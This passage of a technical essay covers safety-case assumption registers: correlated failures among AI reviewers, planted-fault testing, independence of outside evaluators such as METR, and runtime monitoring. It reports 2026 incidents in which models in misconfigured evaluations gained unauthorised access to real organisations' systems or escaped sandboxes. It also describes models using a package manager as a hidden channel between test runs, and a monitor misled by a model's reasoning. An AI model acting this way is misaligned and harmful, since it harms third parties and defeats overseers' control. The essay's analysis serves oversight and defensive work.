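The first term is the squared mean failure rate, which is what independence predicts. The second is the variance of the difficulty. A variance can't be negative, so in this model a pair of versions never does better on average than independence predicts, and does equally well only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose a tenth of faulty texts are hard to judge, and each of the invented team's reviewers misses half of those and none of the others. Each reviewer's miss rate is 5%, which satisfies A2. Two reviewers both miss a hard text a quarter of the time, which is 2.5% of all faulty texts. The formula gives the same answer, 0.05² + 0.0225 = 0.025, ten times the 0.25% expected if the reviewers were independent. At least two of the three reviewers miss a hard text half the time, so 5% of faulty texts get out, the same share as with a single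 reviewer.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller found an exception in 1989. If two versions come from different methods, A and B, the same input may be hard for one and easy for the other. Each method then has its own difficulty, and the formula becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose reviewers using one method miss half of all arithmetic errors, reviewers using another miss half of all false quotations, and each kind of error makes up a tenth of the faults. Each reviewer then misses 5% of faulty texts, but two reviewers using different methods never miss the same text, which is better than independence. If there are three reviewers and only two methods, two reviewers share a method and both miss 2.5% of faulty texts, so the team would need a third method to get the full benefit.

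### Testing the three reviewers

Suppose that A3 is partly wrong. With probability 0.3 all three reviewers share one outcome on a faulty text, so that they all catch the fault or all miss it, and otherwise they judge independently. Each reviewer still misses 5%, so a test of A2 wouldn't show any difference. But the share of faulty texts that get out rises to

0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.00725 = 0.020,

or about 2.0% instead of 0.725%. C1 is false, although C2 still holds.

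The team can detect this with seeded faults, which are known faults that it plants itself. It sends the same 2,000 faulty texts to all three reviewers and counts how many texts both reviewers in each pair miss. If the two are independent, the expected count is 2,000 × 0.05² = 5. If they share an outcome 30% of the time, the expected count is 2,000 × (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.05²), or about 34.

These counts are far enough apart that the team could decide in advance to reject A3 if any pair jointly misses 13 or more faults. Independent reviewers would fail this test less than 1% of the time, and a pair with the 30% overlap would almost never pass. A test with only 100 seeded faults would be much less useful, because the overlapping pair would have no joint misses nearly one time in five. The team may already be able to answer the question from the test it ran before launch, if all three reviewers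 judged the same texts and somebody kept the individual verdicts.

Checking pairs is nearly enough to establish C1. Whenever a faulty text is released, both reviewers in at least one pair have missed it, so the release rate can't exceed the sum of the three pairs' joint miss rates. If each pair jointly misses at most 0.25% of faulty texts, at most 0.75% are released, even if the three reviewers' misses are related in a more complicated way.

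The team could also skip the pairs and count how many seeded texts at least two reviewers approve. The expected number is about 15 if the reviewers are independent and 40 with the overlap. If no more than eight got through, the team would have 95% confidence that the true rate was below 0.725%, and C1 would no longer depend on A3. But to show with the same confidence that fewer than one faulty text in 100,000 gets out, the team would need about 300,000 seeded faults and no failures. People who want to claim very low failure rates therefore tend to use multiplication instead.

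### Shared mistakes in language models

Measurements on language models suggest that some overlap is normal. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from the Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from the Helm leaderboard. The study measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

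| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, average pair | Same wrong answer if models guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 60% | 33% |

Having the same developer raised the agreement by about seven percentage points on Hugging Face and two on Helm, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about eight on Hugging Face. More accurate models agreed more often even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these factors. Buying reviewers from different companies should therefore help, but only a little.

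They also found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models, so no supplier list would have linked them.

To measure the effect of such overlap, they simulated employers who each use a language model to rank job applicants and interview the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none.

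The 60% figure can't be used directly in the calculation for C1, because it describes what happens when both models are wrong, while A3 is about how often both are wrong at the same time. Reviewers who can only approve or reject always make the same mistake when both are wrong.

Error consistency is a more suitable measure for yes-or-no verdicts. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use it as their starting point. Let c_obs be the share of cases in which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp the share that independence predicts from their accuracies. Then

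k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

For two of the team's reviewers, c_exp is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. With the 30% overlap, c_obs is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.905 = 0.9335, and k is exactly 0.3. Plain agreement rises only from 90.5% to about 93.4%, so a team that tracked it could easily overlook the problem.

Goel and colleagues refined this measure so that it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities a model gives to each option. They too found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

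They also had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them (average correlation 0.84), and for every judge some of this effect remained after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, one Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although on the multiple-choice version the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Reviewers that resemble the drafting system may therefore approve its mistakes, which could undermine A2 as well as A3. The team should also compare each reviewer with the drafting system.

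Part of the trend with accuracy may come from errors in the exams. Kim and colleagues took their questions from MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, and in 2024 Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated that about 6.5% of its questions contain errors. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing a mistake. Accurate models make few other mistakes, so faulty questions account for a larger share of their apparent errors. The models in both studies are also old. Today's models are much more accurate, so their mistakes might overlap more, but the team would learn more from testing its own three reviewers.

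### Shared owners, hosts and origins

Comparing participants' errors shows how they behaved during a test. It can't show that one supplier could later change two reviewers, so the team also has to find out who and what the participants have in common.

| What participants may share | What to check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Company records, contracts and major investors | Informal influence, and permissions that one owner has given another, as at Ronin |
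| Keys | Everyone who can make each key sign, as well as its official holder | Secret copies, and signers who rely on the same false display, as at Bybit |
| Host | Cloud accounts, administrators and data centres | Separate accounts that run the same faulty software |
| Base model | Suppliers' statements about the model behind each product | Undisclosed links, and unrelated models that find the same texts hard |
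| Training data | Suppliers' lists of sources | Sources that suppliers keep secret, and misconceptions that appear in many sources |

These checks are better at disproving independence than at establishing it, because reviewers that pass every check may still fail together, as Knight and Leveson's programs did. The results can also suggest improvements, such as replacing one of three language-model reviewers with a program that looks up every figure and quotation in the original source. The program would probably have different weaknesses from the language models, and Littlewood and Miller's covariance can be negative when weaknesses differ.

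### Outside evaluators

Similar doubts apply to the people who check AI companies. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

Gyges (2026) had argued a month earlier, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR isn't independent enough to do this job. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit.

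The article also objects to METR's finances. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise cost a lot. It also received $10 million from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects everyone expected the money to end up at METR but admits this can't be proved.

Two further objections would apply to any evaluator in METR's position, no matter how independent it was. METR has about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

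METR discloses much of this itself. It says on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens, and it reported in its *Updates* in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR doesn't seem to have answered Gyges directly, but it had said before the dispute that it never meant to claim to be auditing companies or providing meaningful oversight. That answers the charge of false advertising better than the question of whether Anthropic should rely on METR for oversight now.

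A METR assessment from November shows why readers care about these ties. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. Anthropic didn't pay for the work but supplied tokens. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

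METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say whether they depended on the missing evidence. But readers can't check that evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgement where its independence matters most.

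Disclosure rules can also miss important ties. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, examines AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. Its checklist covers people who work for the AI company at the time of the evaluation, but not people who recently left or hope to join. One evaluator on METR's November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the correct answer on the checklist was still "No". METR disclosed the talks in its notes on the assessment. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

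Bak-Coleman also notes that AEF-1 bars the company under review from controlling the evaluator but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. In November OpenAI named Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, as one of its assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it, but the stake alone wouldn't disqualify Goodfire. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

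Other evaluators have different ties. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much research on AI risk. Accenture's consultants probably have fewer friends at Anthropic than METR's researchers do, but they have more reason to please Anthropic because it is their client. Using one evaluator of each kind could work better than using two of the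 same kind, if each is free to publish its findings.

METR's record is some evidence that friendship and free tokens haven't stopped it from reporting problems. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, and in March METR reported several new weaknesses. In October Jurkovic and colleagues bluntly criticised gaps in Anthropic's Risk Report. But people with similar training, friends and views about AI might still overlook the same danger, even if they are honest and willing to criticise each other. Cotra's proposal to publish as much evidence as possible would help, because people outside that circle could then look for what both sides had missed.

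Companies could also test evaluators with planted problems, as the invented team tests its reviewers. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which could use the model but not see its internal workings or training data, failed. A company could plant a series of such problems and count how many its own staff and an outside evaluator both miss. Suppose it plants 20, and each group misses a fifth of them. The expected number of joint misses is 0.8 if the groups are independent and 4 if they miss exactly the same problems, so the test has a fair chance of exposing a complete overlap. With the 30% overlap from the reviewers' example, the expected number is only about 1.8, and 20 problems would be too few to distinguish that from independence.

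## Detecting a broken assumption after deployment

A test of the three reviewers shows only how they performed that day. The supplier can later change a model, and the person who rereads the texts can start skimming. To notice such changes, the team has to choose a way to measure whether each assumption still holds while the service runs, and decide beforehand how to respond if one doesn't.

### Turning an assumption into an indicator

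A5 is hard to check because nobody can see whether a person is reading, but the team can see how long each text stays open before the person approves it. Most people read around 250 words a minute, so a 1,500-word text takes about six minutes, and someone who approves it after 40 seconds hasn't read it. The team could log the reading speed for every text and set the threshold at 1,000 words a minute.

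A reading speed above the threshold shows that A5 is false, but a normal speed doesn't show that it is true, since the person may have left the text open without reading it. The second half of A5, that the person misses at most 5% of faulty texts, needs its own check because reading speed is poor evidence about it.

The alert should go to A5's owner and to someone who can stop releases, because a warning is useless if it doesn't reach the people who decide. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) recalls that the design of the Space Shuttle's rocket boosters assumed that their rubber seals would fail independently. Tests disproved this years before the Challenger accident, but nobody recorded the change in the database at the centre where officials made the launch decision.

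The team also has to decide which claim to suspend, and it can use the support sets to do so. If only the A5 alarm goes off, C2 still has {A1, A2, A4}, and releases can continue while somebody investigates. If a version mismatch has already put A4 in doubt, the same alarm leaves C2 with no support, and releases should stop. The right response therefore depends on which other alarms are open, and a short program can determine it immediately by crossing out every support set that contains a doubtful assumption.

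### Requirements monitoring and leading indicators

In 1995 Stephen Fickas and Martin Feather proposed requirements monitoring, which means adding code to a running system to collect evidence on whether it still meets its requirements. They had in mind business software that stays in use for years while its surroundings change. Suppose an office buys ten licences for a program, assuming that no more than ten people will need it at once. As the office grows, this assumption fails more often each month, and a count of refused requests would show the trend early. The office may be able to tolerate a few refusals, so it could set the threshold for refusals at 2% of requests in any month.

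Leveson extended the idea from software to whole organisations. In this approach, a leading indicator is a sign that a safety-related assumption has failed or is close to failing. Leveson borrows signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions from Dewar, and adds assumption checking to look for changes that nobody planned for. Each indicator needs a record of the assumptions it concerns, how and when to check it, and what to do if those assumptions have failed. Leveson wants the response decided in advance because people tend to explain warnings away, and suggests that an independent group may need to do the monitoring.

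One of Leveson's examples is a NASA safety authority created after the loss of the shuttle Columbia. Engineers needed its approval to depart from technical requirements, and the arrangement depended on the assumption that they would ask for it. If approvals took too long, they might start bypassing the process. Leveson therefore suggests tracking the approval time, which could rise before anyone broke the rule.

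Leveson would consider every assumption that could plausibly fail during a system's lifetime, because estimates of likelihood can be badly wrong. The Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries were estimated to fail once in 10 million flight hours, but failed twice in the first 52,000. Considering every such assumption could produce an unmanageable list. An analysis of the NASA authority found 250 risks, although most didn't need continual monitoring. The shuttle programme was already collecting 600 measurements a month before the Columbia accident, and none of them helped to predict it.

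Some evidence suggests that a structured search finds useful indicators. Ioannis Dokas and colleagues tried a related method at a drinking-water plant and found 43 warning signs, only six of which the staff already used. The plant adopted 14, but this doesn't show that the method prevented an accident.

The current edition of UL 4600 (UL, 2023) covers how to build and evaluate a safety argument for an autonomous vehicle. Its safety performance indicators use thresholds to test particular claims in the safety case, whereas an ordinary performance figure, such as average journey time, may not be connected to any claim.

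*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) distinguishes leading indicators, such as faults in a vehicle's perception, from lagging ones, such as its accident rate. For the invented team, reading speed is a leading indicator and the number of faults that readers report is a lagging one. Lagging indicators are often better evidence because they measure the harm itself, but they are available only after the harm has happened.

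### Dynamic safety cases

In October 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* called for research on when and how developers should update safety cases after deployment. Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases later that year. Their system stores the argument in a form that software can partly check and links its claims to indicators like those in UL 4600. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the software identifies the affected part of the argument so that people can revise it.

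Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated this on a safety case template for hacking capabilities. For example, if a new tool made a model much better at the test tasks, the developer would have to reconsider the claim that the model gives attackers little help. They stress that the original argument still has to be right.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) requires evidence to have timestamps and automatic links to earlier versions, so that people can tell which system a result describes. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), on automated vehicles, says the argument should never be invalid after deployment. An indicator would then have to warn the team before the claim fails, so for A2 the team could set the threshold at a 4% miss rate instead of 5%.

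*CUBICS* (2026) points out that most monitors report only whether a system has violated a constraint, not how confident people should still be in the claim. The subjective-logic method updates that confidence as new data arrive. This would suit A2, because a reviewer's miss rate can rise gradually, but it would add little for A4, because the versions either match or don't.

An alarm can also trigger an automatic response. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes SMIRK, an automotive system whose safety case comes with a monitor for inputs outside the expected range. When the monitor detects one, the system can stop a potentially unreliable output from affecting the car.

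### What a clean record is worth

The team can check some assumptions continuously and others only by sampling. A few are almost impossible to check.

| Assumption | How the team or developer can check it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A4: the versions in service are the versions tested | Continuously, by comparing the fingerprint on every verdict with the test record | The supplier changes a model behind an unchanged label |
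| A1: every text goes through review | Continuously, by comparing every text with its approved version at release | A text leaves by another route |
| A2: each reviewer misses at most 5% of faulty texts | By sampling. A person rereads some texts and counts the faults each reviewer missed | The person misses the same faults, or the sample is too small |
| Nobody kept a copy of the secret behind a trusted setup | Hardly at all | Somebody did, and uses it quietly |
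| Anthropic's list of eight pathways to catastrophe is sufficient | Hardly at all | There is a ninth that nobody is watching |

A3 also needs sampling with planted faults. For the last two rows, the absence of alarms is very weak evidence that the assumption holds, because alarms would be unlikely even if it were false. As with the 737 MAX, it's usually better to depend less on such assumptions than to invent an indicator for them.

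A sample with no violations puts an upper limit on how often an assumption is likely to fail. If a fraction p of cases violate the assumption, the chance of finding no violations in n independently sampled cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest violation rate that the sample can't rule out with 95% confidence. For a large sample, this rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

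Suppose the team has no automatic check for A1. It picks 300 released texts at random and finds that all of them went through review. The upper bound on the share released without review is 3/300, or 1%. If the service releases 10,000 texts a month, as many as 100 of them could still be going out without review.

That is too many for C1, which allows no unreviewed texts. If the team relaxed C1 to 0.8%, about 0.075% of faulty texts could skip review, and the team would need 3/0.00075 = 4,000 clean samples. Even then, the calculation depends on faulty texts skipping review no more often than sound ones, which is doubtful if people skip review when they are in a hurry.

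The rule also assumes that the check detects every violation. If it detects only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. The samples must also be independent. An evaluator who inspects 300 runs on one sealed network learns almost nothing about other networks, because every run checks the same settings.

### The 2026 evaluation incidents

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills with exercises in which a model must find a secret on another machine. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes exercises in which Claude was told in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected it to the internet, and Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. One partner company, Irregular, had built all the evaluations involved.

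| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | The earliest known incident takes place |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins to review its own evaluations and stops all cybersecurity evaluations the same day |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations |
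| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its report |
| August | Anthropic discovers that its review missed a set of transcripts, and finds the fourth incident in them |
| 9 September | Anthropic publishes the fourth incident and the results of a much larger search |

The models ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking, because Anthropic wanted to measure what they could do. The safety of outsiders therefore depended heavily on the network being closed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had been relying largely on this one layer of defence. A register would have listed isolation as an assumption that the safety claim depended on, with no backup if it failed.

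A quick check would probably have caught the fault on the first day. Before each run, a script on every machine in the exercise could try to contact a harmless server the evaluators own, and cancel the run if it got a reply. This would take seconds, whereas each run in the incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic lists validating all internet access paths among the measures that could have prevented the incidents, and it now asks its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

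The script would not have caught OpenAI's incident, because those models used an unknown flaw to escape from a sealed environment. Detecting such an escape requires a monitor that keeps working throughout the run. Anthropic has since built one that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Evaluators also can't count on the victims to notice. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had detected the activity. In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) did get a security alert, because a model in a misconfigured evaluation tried to get into the institute's own evaluation systems from an external service.

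The search for past incidents also relied on an unstated assumption that the list of transcripts was complete. Anthropic's first scan covered 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, but the scan relied on an AI agent's search and missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic noticed this only while assembling material for METR. A register entry for "we have found every incident" should have included that assumption.

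Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring, but four cases are a small test of the search, because a search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four one time in 16.

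### Checks that share the fault they look for

The false statement about internet access also affected a monitor. Anthropic tested whether the system it uses to review internal AI activity after the fact would have flagged the incident involving Mythos 5, one of the four models. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that the environment was a simulation, and this led the monitor to classify the actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and gave the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50% of the actions.

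A check should therefore use evidence that the suspected fault can't affect. A record of network connections would still have shown outside traffic, whatever Claude and the monitor concluded. But hiding the model's reasoning from every monitor would be a mistake. In the incident with an internal research model, the monitor would have raised an alarm mainly because the model noticed the harm and wrote about it. It is safer to run one monitor that sees the reasoning and another that doesn't.

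Anthropic had also relied too much on that reasoning. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude seemed to believe that its targets were simulated. It withdrew this judgement in September. When it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs without the preceding context, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

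Anthropic now tells evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". If somebody misconfigures the network, the old statement becomes false, but the new instruction still applies. Better wording may not be enough. In Anthropic's experiments, clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference to Mythos 5's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

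### False alarms

Suppose the team samples texts every week to check whether a reviewer's miss rate has risen, and sets the alarm threshold so that a reviewer whose miss rate hasn't risen triggers it in 5% of weeks. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^52, or about 93%.

Most alarms will be false if real failures are rare. Suppose the reviewer's performance really drops in 10 out of 1,000 weeks, and the check detects nine of them. The other 990 weeks produce about 50 false alarms, so only about 15% of alarms are genuine. If the team repeats the check on fresh texts before it suspends a claim, about three-quarters of the confirmed alarms will be genuine, but only about eight of the ten drops will be detected by both checks.

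Whether to wait for a second check depends on the consequences of being wrong. Cancelling an evaluation because of a false network alarm wastes a few minutes, so the evaluators should stop at the first alarm. Suspending C2 might halt the whole service, so the team could let releases continue during a quick second check if the person in A5 is still reading every text.

People who see many false alarms start to dismiss real ones. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. The invented team could require a written reason for every dismissal, as it does when it answers a defeater.

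Another way to reduce false alarms is to turn the monitor off, but this can leave a gap where the risk is highest. Anthropic understandably doesn't use its usual hacking classifiers in cybersecurity evaluations, because the exercise asks the model to attack something and the classifiers flag too much. But a closed exercise doesn't involve outside connections, so an alarm for those should go off only if something is wrong.

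People can also silence an alarm by moving its threshold. Leveson describes how managers at the Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, stopped using the refrigeration unit that kept a dangerous chemical cool. Staff raised the high-temperature alarm's threshold to match, which removed the early warning. The plant released the chemical in 1984, in one of the worst industrial accidents in history. Anyone changing a threshold should have to show that the safety claims that depend on it still hold at the new value.

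### Assumptions that decay

An assumption can become false even if nobody changes the system. Leveson gives the example of airspace that becomes more crowded than the designers of an air traffic control system expected. People's behaviour changes too. The person in A5 may read less carefully after six months without finding a fault. Knowledge also advances, as when mathematicians found the attack on SIDH.

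Oversight methods can become less reliable as the models they monitor improve. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that visible reasoning, among other things, is becoming a weaker basis for oversight.

Developers sometimes work to improve an ability that their safety case depends on the model lacking. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The argument depends on the model lacking enough stealth or enough situational awareness to do so. But situational awareness also makes a model more useful, so developers have a reason to improve it. The reviewers want the safety case to explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

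They also ask for a justification of how long the case stays valid. According to Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card, if a model stays below DeepMind's alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular test will stay below the danger level too. This gives the result a rough expiry date, but only if capabilities don't rise too fast between tests. The result should therefore also expire when a new model performs much better than expected.

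A rough calculation can help set the retest date for an assumption that can fail without visible signs. Suppose there is a 1% chance each week that the supplier changes a reviewer behind an unchanged label. The chance of a change is about 10% after ten weeks and 12% after 13 weeks, roughly the 90 days in A4's entry. If the team will accept at most a 10% chance, it should retest after ten weeks, or test more often for unannounced changes.

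An expired assumption should be removed from the support sets, just as if an alarm had gone off. Otherwise people will be tempted to postpone the expiry date whenever it arrives. On 31 May the owner of A4 should have to produce a new test of the reviewers, and C1 should stay suspended until there is one.

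## A register for an AI deployment, and its limits

Most of the practices described so far come from fields with advantages that AI developers lack. Cryptographers have theorems, verification engineers have kernels that check every step, and an aircraft doesn't behave differently because an inspector is watching. The invented team can borrow from all of these fields, but some of the practices are less useful for an AI deployment.

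### What transfers from other fields

The designers of MLS state what an attacker gains by taking over each service. The team can do the same for its own components.

| What the attacker controls | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | Fails. A faulty text needs only one more approval, so up to 10% can pass | Holds only if A5 does |
| The supplier that hosts two reviewers | Fails. Any text can get two approvals | Holds only if A5 does |
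| The person who rereads the texts | Holds | Holds through A1, A2 and A4 |
| The release gate | Fails | Fails. The gate can release texts that nobody has reviewed or reread |

The last row contains something that the support sets don't show, which is that one faulty gate could break both A1 and A5.

Joshua Clymer and colleagues recommend something similar for AI in *Safety Cases* (2024), with developers first assessing what each subsystem could cause on its own, then what several could cause together. The second step is harder than in cryptography, where components exchange messages in fixed formats. AI reviewers read free text, so a corrupt drafting system could put instructions to them in its drafts. AI systems may also find channels that nobody planned. In *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty*, Autio (2026) recounts how OpenAI's models, before they reached Hugging Face's systems, used an internal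 package manager as a message board to share discoveries across test runs that were supposed to be independent.

Dependency lists transfer only partly to AI deployments. *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues, 2025) translates the GSN standard into a vocabulary and rules that software can process. If somebody marks an assumption as invalid, a rule marks the elements attached to it as invalid too. Confirming an assumption doesn't make those elements valid, because they may have other problems. The example case concerns a language model's resistance to hostile inputs such as jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions.

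The researchers checked the rules for contradictions and wrote 15 questions that engineers, domain experts and auditors might ask, such as which goals the defeater "Jailbreak" affects and which evidence is more than 180 days old. They then turned the questions into database queries. This tests whether the software can retrieve what people have entered, but not whether its users notice a broken assumption sooner or withdraw the right claims. OntoGSN follows the GSN standard sentence by sentence, so, like GSN, it probably can't record that either of C2's arguments is enough. Unlike Lean, it doesn't check what the statements mean, so it can't reveal an assumption that nobody has recorded.

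Even a proof can depend on a premise that nobody can check. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* discusses an upper bound that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues derived for the probability that an AI system causes harm. The bound holds only if one of the theories the system considers describes the world correctly, in enough detail to predict harm. For a system with open-ended uses, checking this would require solving much of the original safety problem. Register software could list the premise but would have no evidence to record for it.

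Tracing tables and conditions for the deployer transfer more easily, because they don't need a theorem. But whoever writes a condition has to specify which deployment it covers. Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro applies to "internal deployment". *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that this could mean a few research teams or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. The safety case also doesn't specify whether the "AI model" includes the tools, memory and safeguards around it.

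Recorded defeaters need the least adaptation, since anyone can write down a doubt in ordinary language, but getting the doubt answered is harder. DeepMind listed some defeaters of its own and maintained that its conclusion would still hold in the near future. According to the reviewers, it didn't estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable.

### The completed register

Suppose the team has now tested the three reviewers together and tested the person who rereads the texts. The wording of A1 includes corrections based on KRACK, the duplicated packets in Chapar and the supplier's limit on text length. Each entry also has a named owner, omitted here to save space.

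| Assumption | Dependent claims | Evidence | Indicator and threshold | Expiry | Action on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1.** Every released text is identical to one that at least two different reviewers approved after reading all of it | C1. Also C2, unless A5 holds | Tests of the release gate, including missing and duplicated approvals | One fingerprint that doesn't match two approvals | 31 May, or any change to the gate | Withdraw C1. Stop all releases, because the text may have skipped the person in A5 as well |
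| **A2.** Each tested reviewer misses at most 5% of faulty texts | C1. Also C2, unless A5 holds | The test of 2 March, on planted faults | A miss rate above 4% on fresh planted faults | 31 May | Repeat the check. If it confirms the rise, withdraw C1 and bring in the reserve reviewer. Test the new trio together before restoring C1 |
| **A3.** The reviewers miss faults independently of one another | C1 | A joint test on 2,000 planted faults | 13 or more joint misses by any pair in a repeat test | 31 May, or any change of reviewer | Withdraw C1 and report C2. Replace one of the pair with a different kind of check |
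| **A4.** The three reviewers have the same model version, instructions and settings as in the test | C1. Also C2, unless A5 holds | The configuration record and the supplier's version labels | One mismatched label or fingerprint, or changed verdicts on a fixed weekly set of texts | 31 May | Withdraw C1. Release only texts that the person in A5 has reread. Retest |
| **A5.** A person rereads every text before release and misses at most 5% of the faulty ones | C2, unless A1, A2 and A4 hold | A trial in which the person missed 12 of 400 planted faults | One text approved at more than 1,000 words a minute | 31 May, or a change of person | Continue if A1, A2 and A4 have no open alarms. Otherwise stop releases |

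Every assumption in the register has evidence and a threshold, and C2 has two separate arguments. But the evidence for A2, A3 and A5 comes from faults the team planted, and no entry connects these to the faults that occur in live texts.

### The missing sixth premise

The team has been relying on another assumption all along:

- **A6:** faults in live texts resemble the faults used in testing closely enough that the measured miss rates, both separate and joint, still apply.

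Suppose the team planted only wrong figures and false quotations, but a fifth of live faults are omissions, such as a missing safety warning. A reviewer can't compare an omission with anything on the page, so each reviewer misses 60% of them. Even if the reviewers err independently, at least two of the three miss an omission 64.8% of the time. Omissions that pass review make up 0.2 × 0.648, or about 13%, of all faulty texts. If the person also misses 60% of those, about 7.8% of faulty texts are released. In this case C1 and C2 are both false, although every test result in the register is accurate.

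The mistake was in an inference step. The team concluded that each reviewer in service misses at most 5% of faulty texts, because A2 gives that figure for the tested reviewers and under A4 the reviewers in service are the same ones. But an unchanged reviewer may miss more than 5% if the faults are unlike those in the test. De Kleer's system would have accepted the step.

The same mistake is less obvious in A5, which refers to all faulty texts although the trial covered only planted ones. Once the team rewords A5 to match its evidence, the argument needs A6 there too.

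| Claim | Support as first recorded | Support with A6 included |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | {A1, A2, A3, A4} | {A1, A2, A3, A4, A6} |
| C2 | {A1, A2, A4} and {A5} | {A1, A2, A4, A6} and {A5, A6} |

If A6 is false, C2 loses both of its support sets, although it had seemed that C2 would still be supported if any one assumption failed. The team had earlier put the chance that C2 was false at no more than 6%. If A6 has a 15% chance of being false, that limit rises to 21%.

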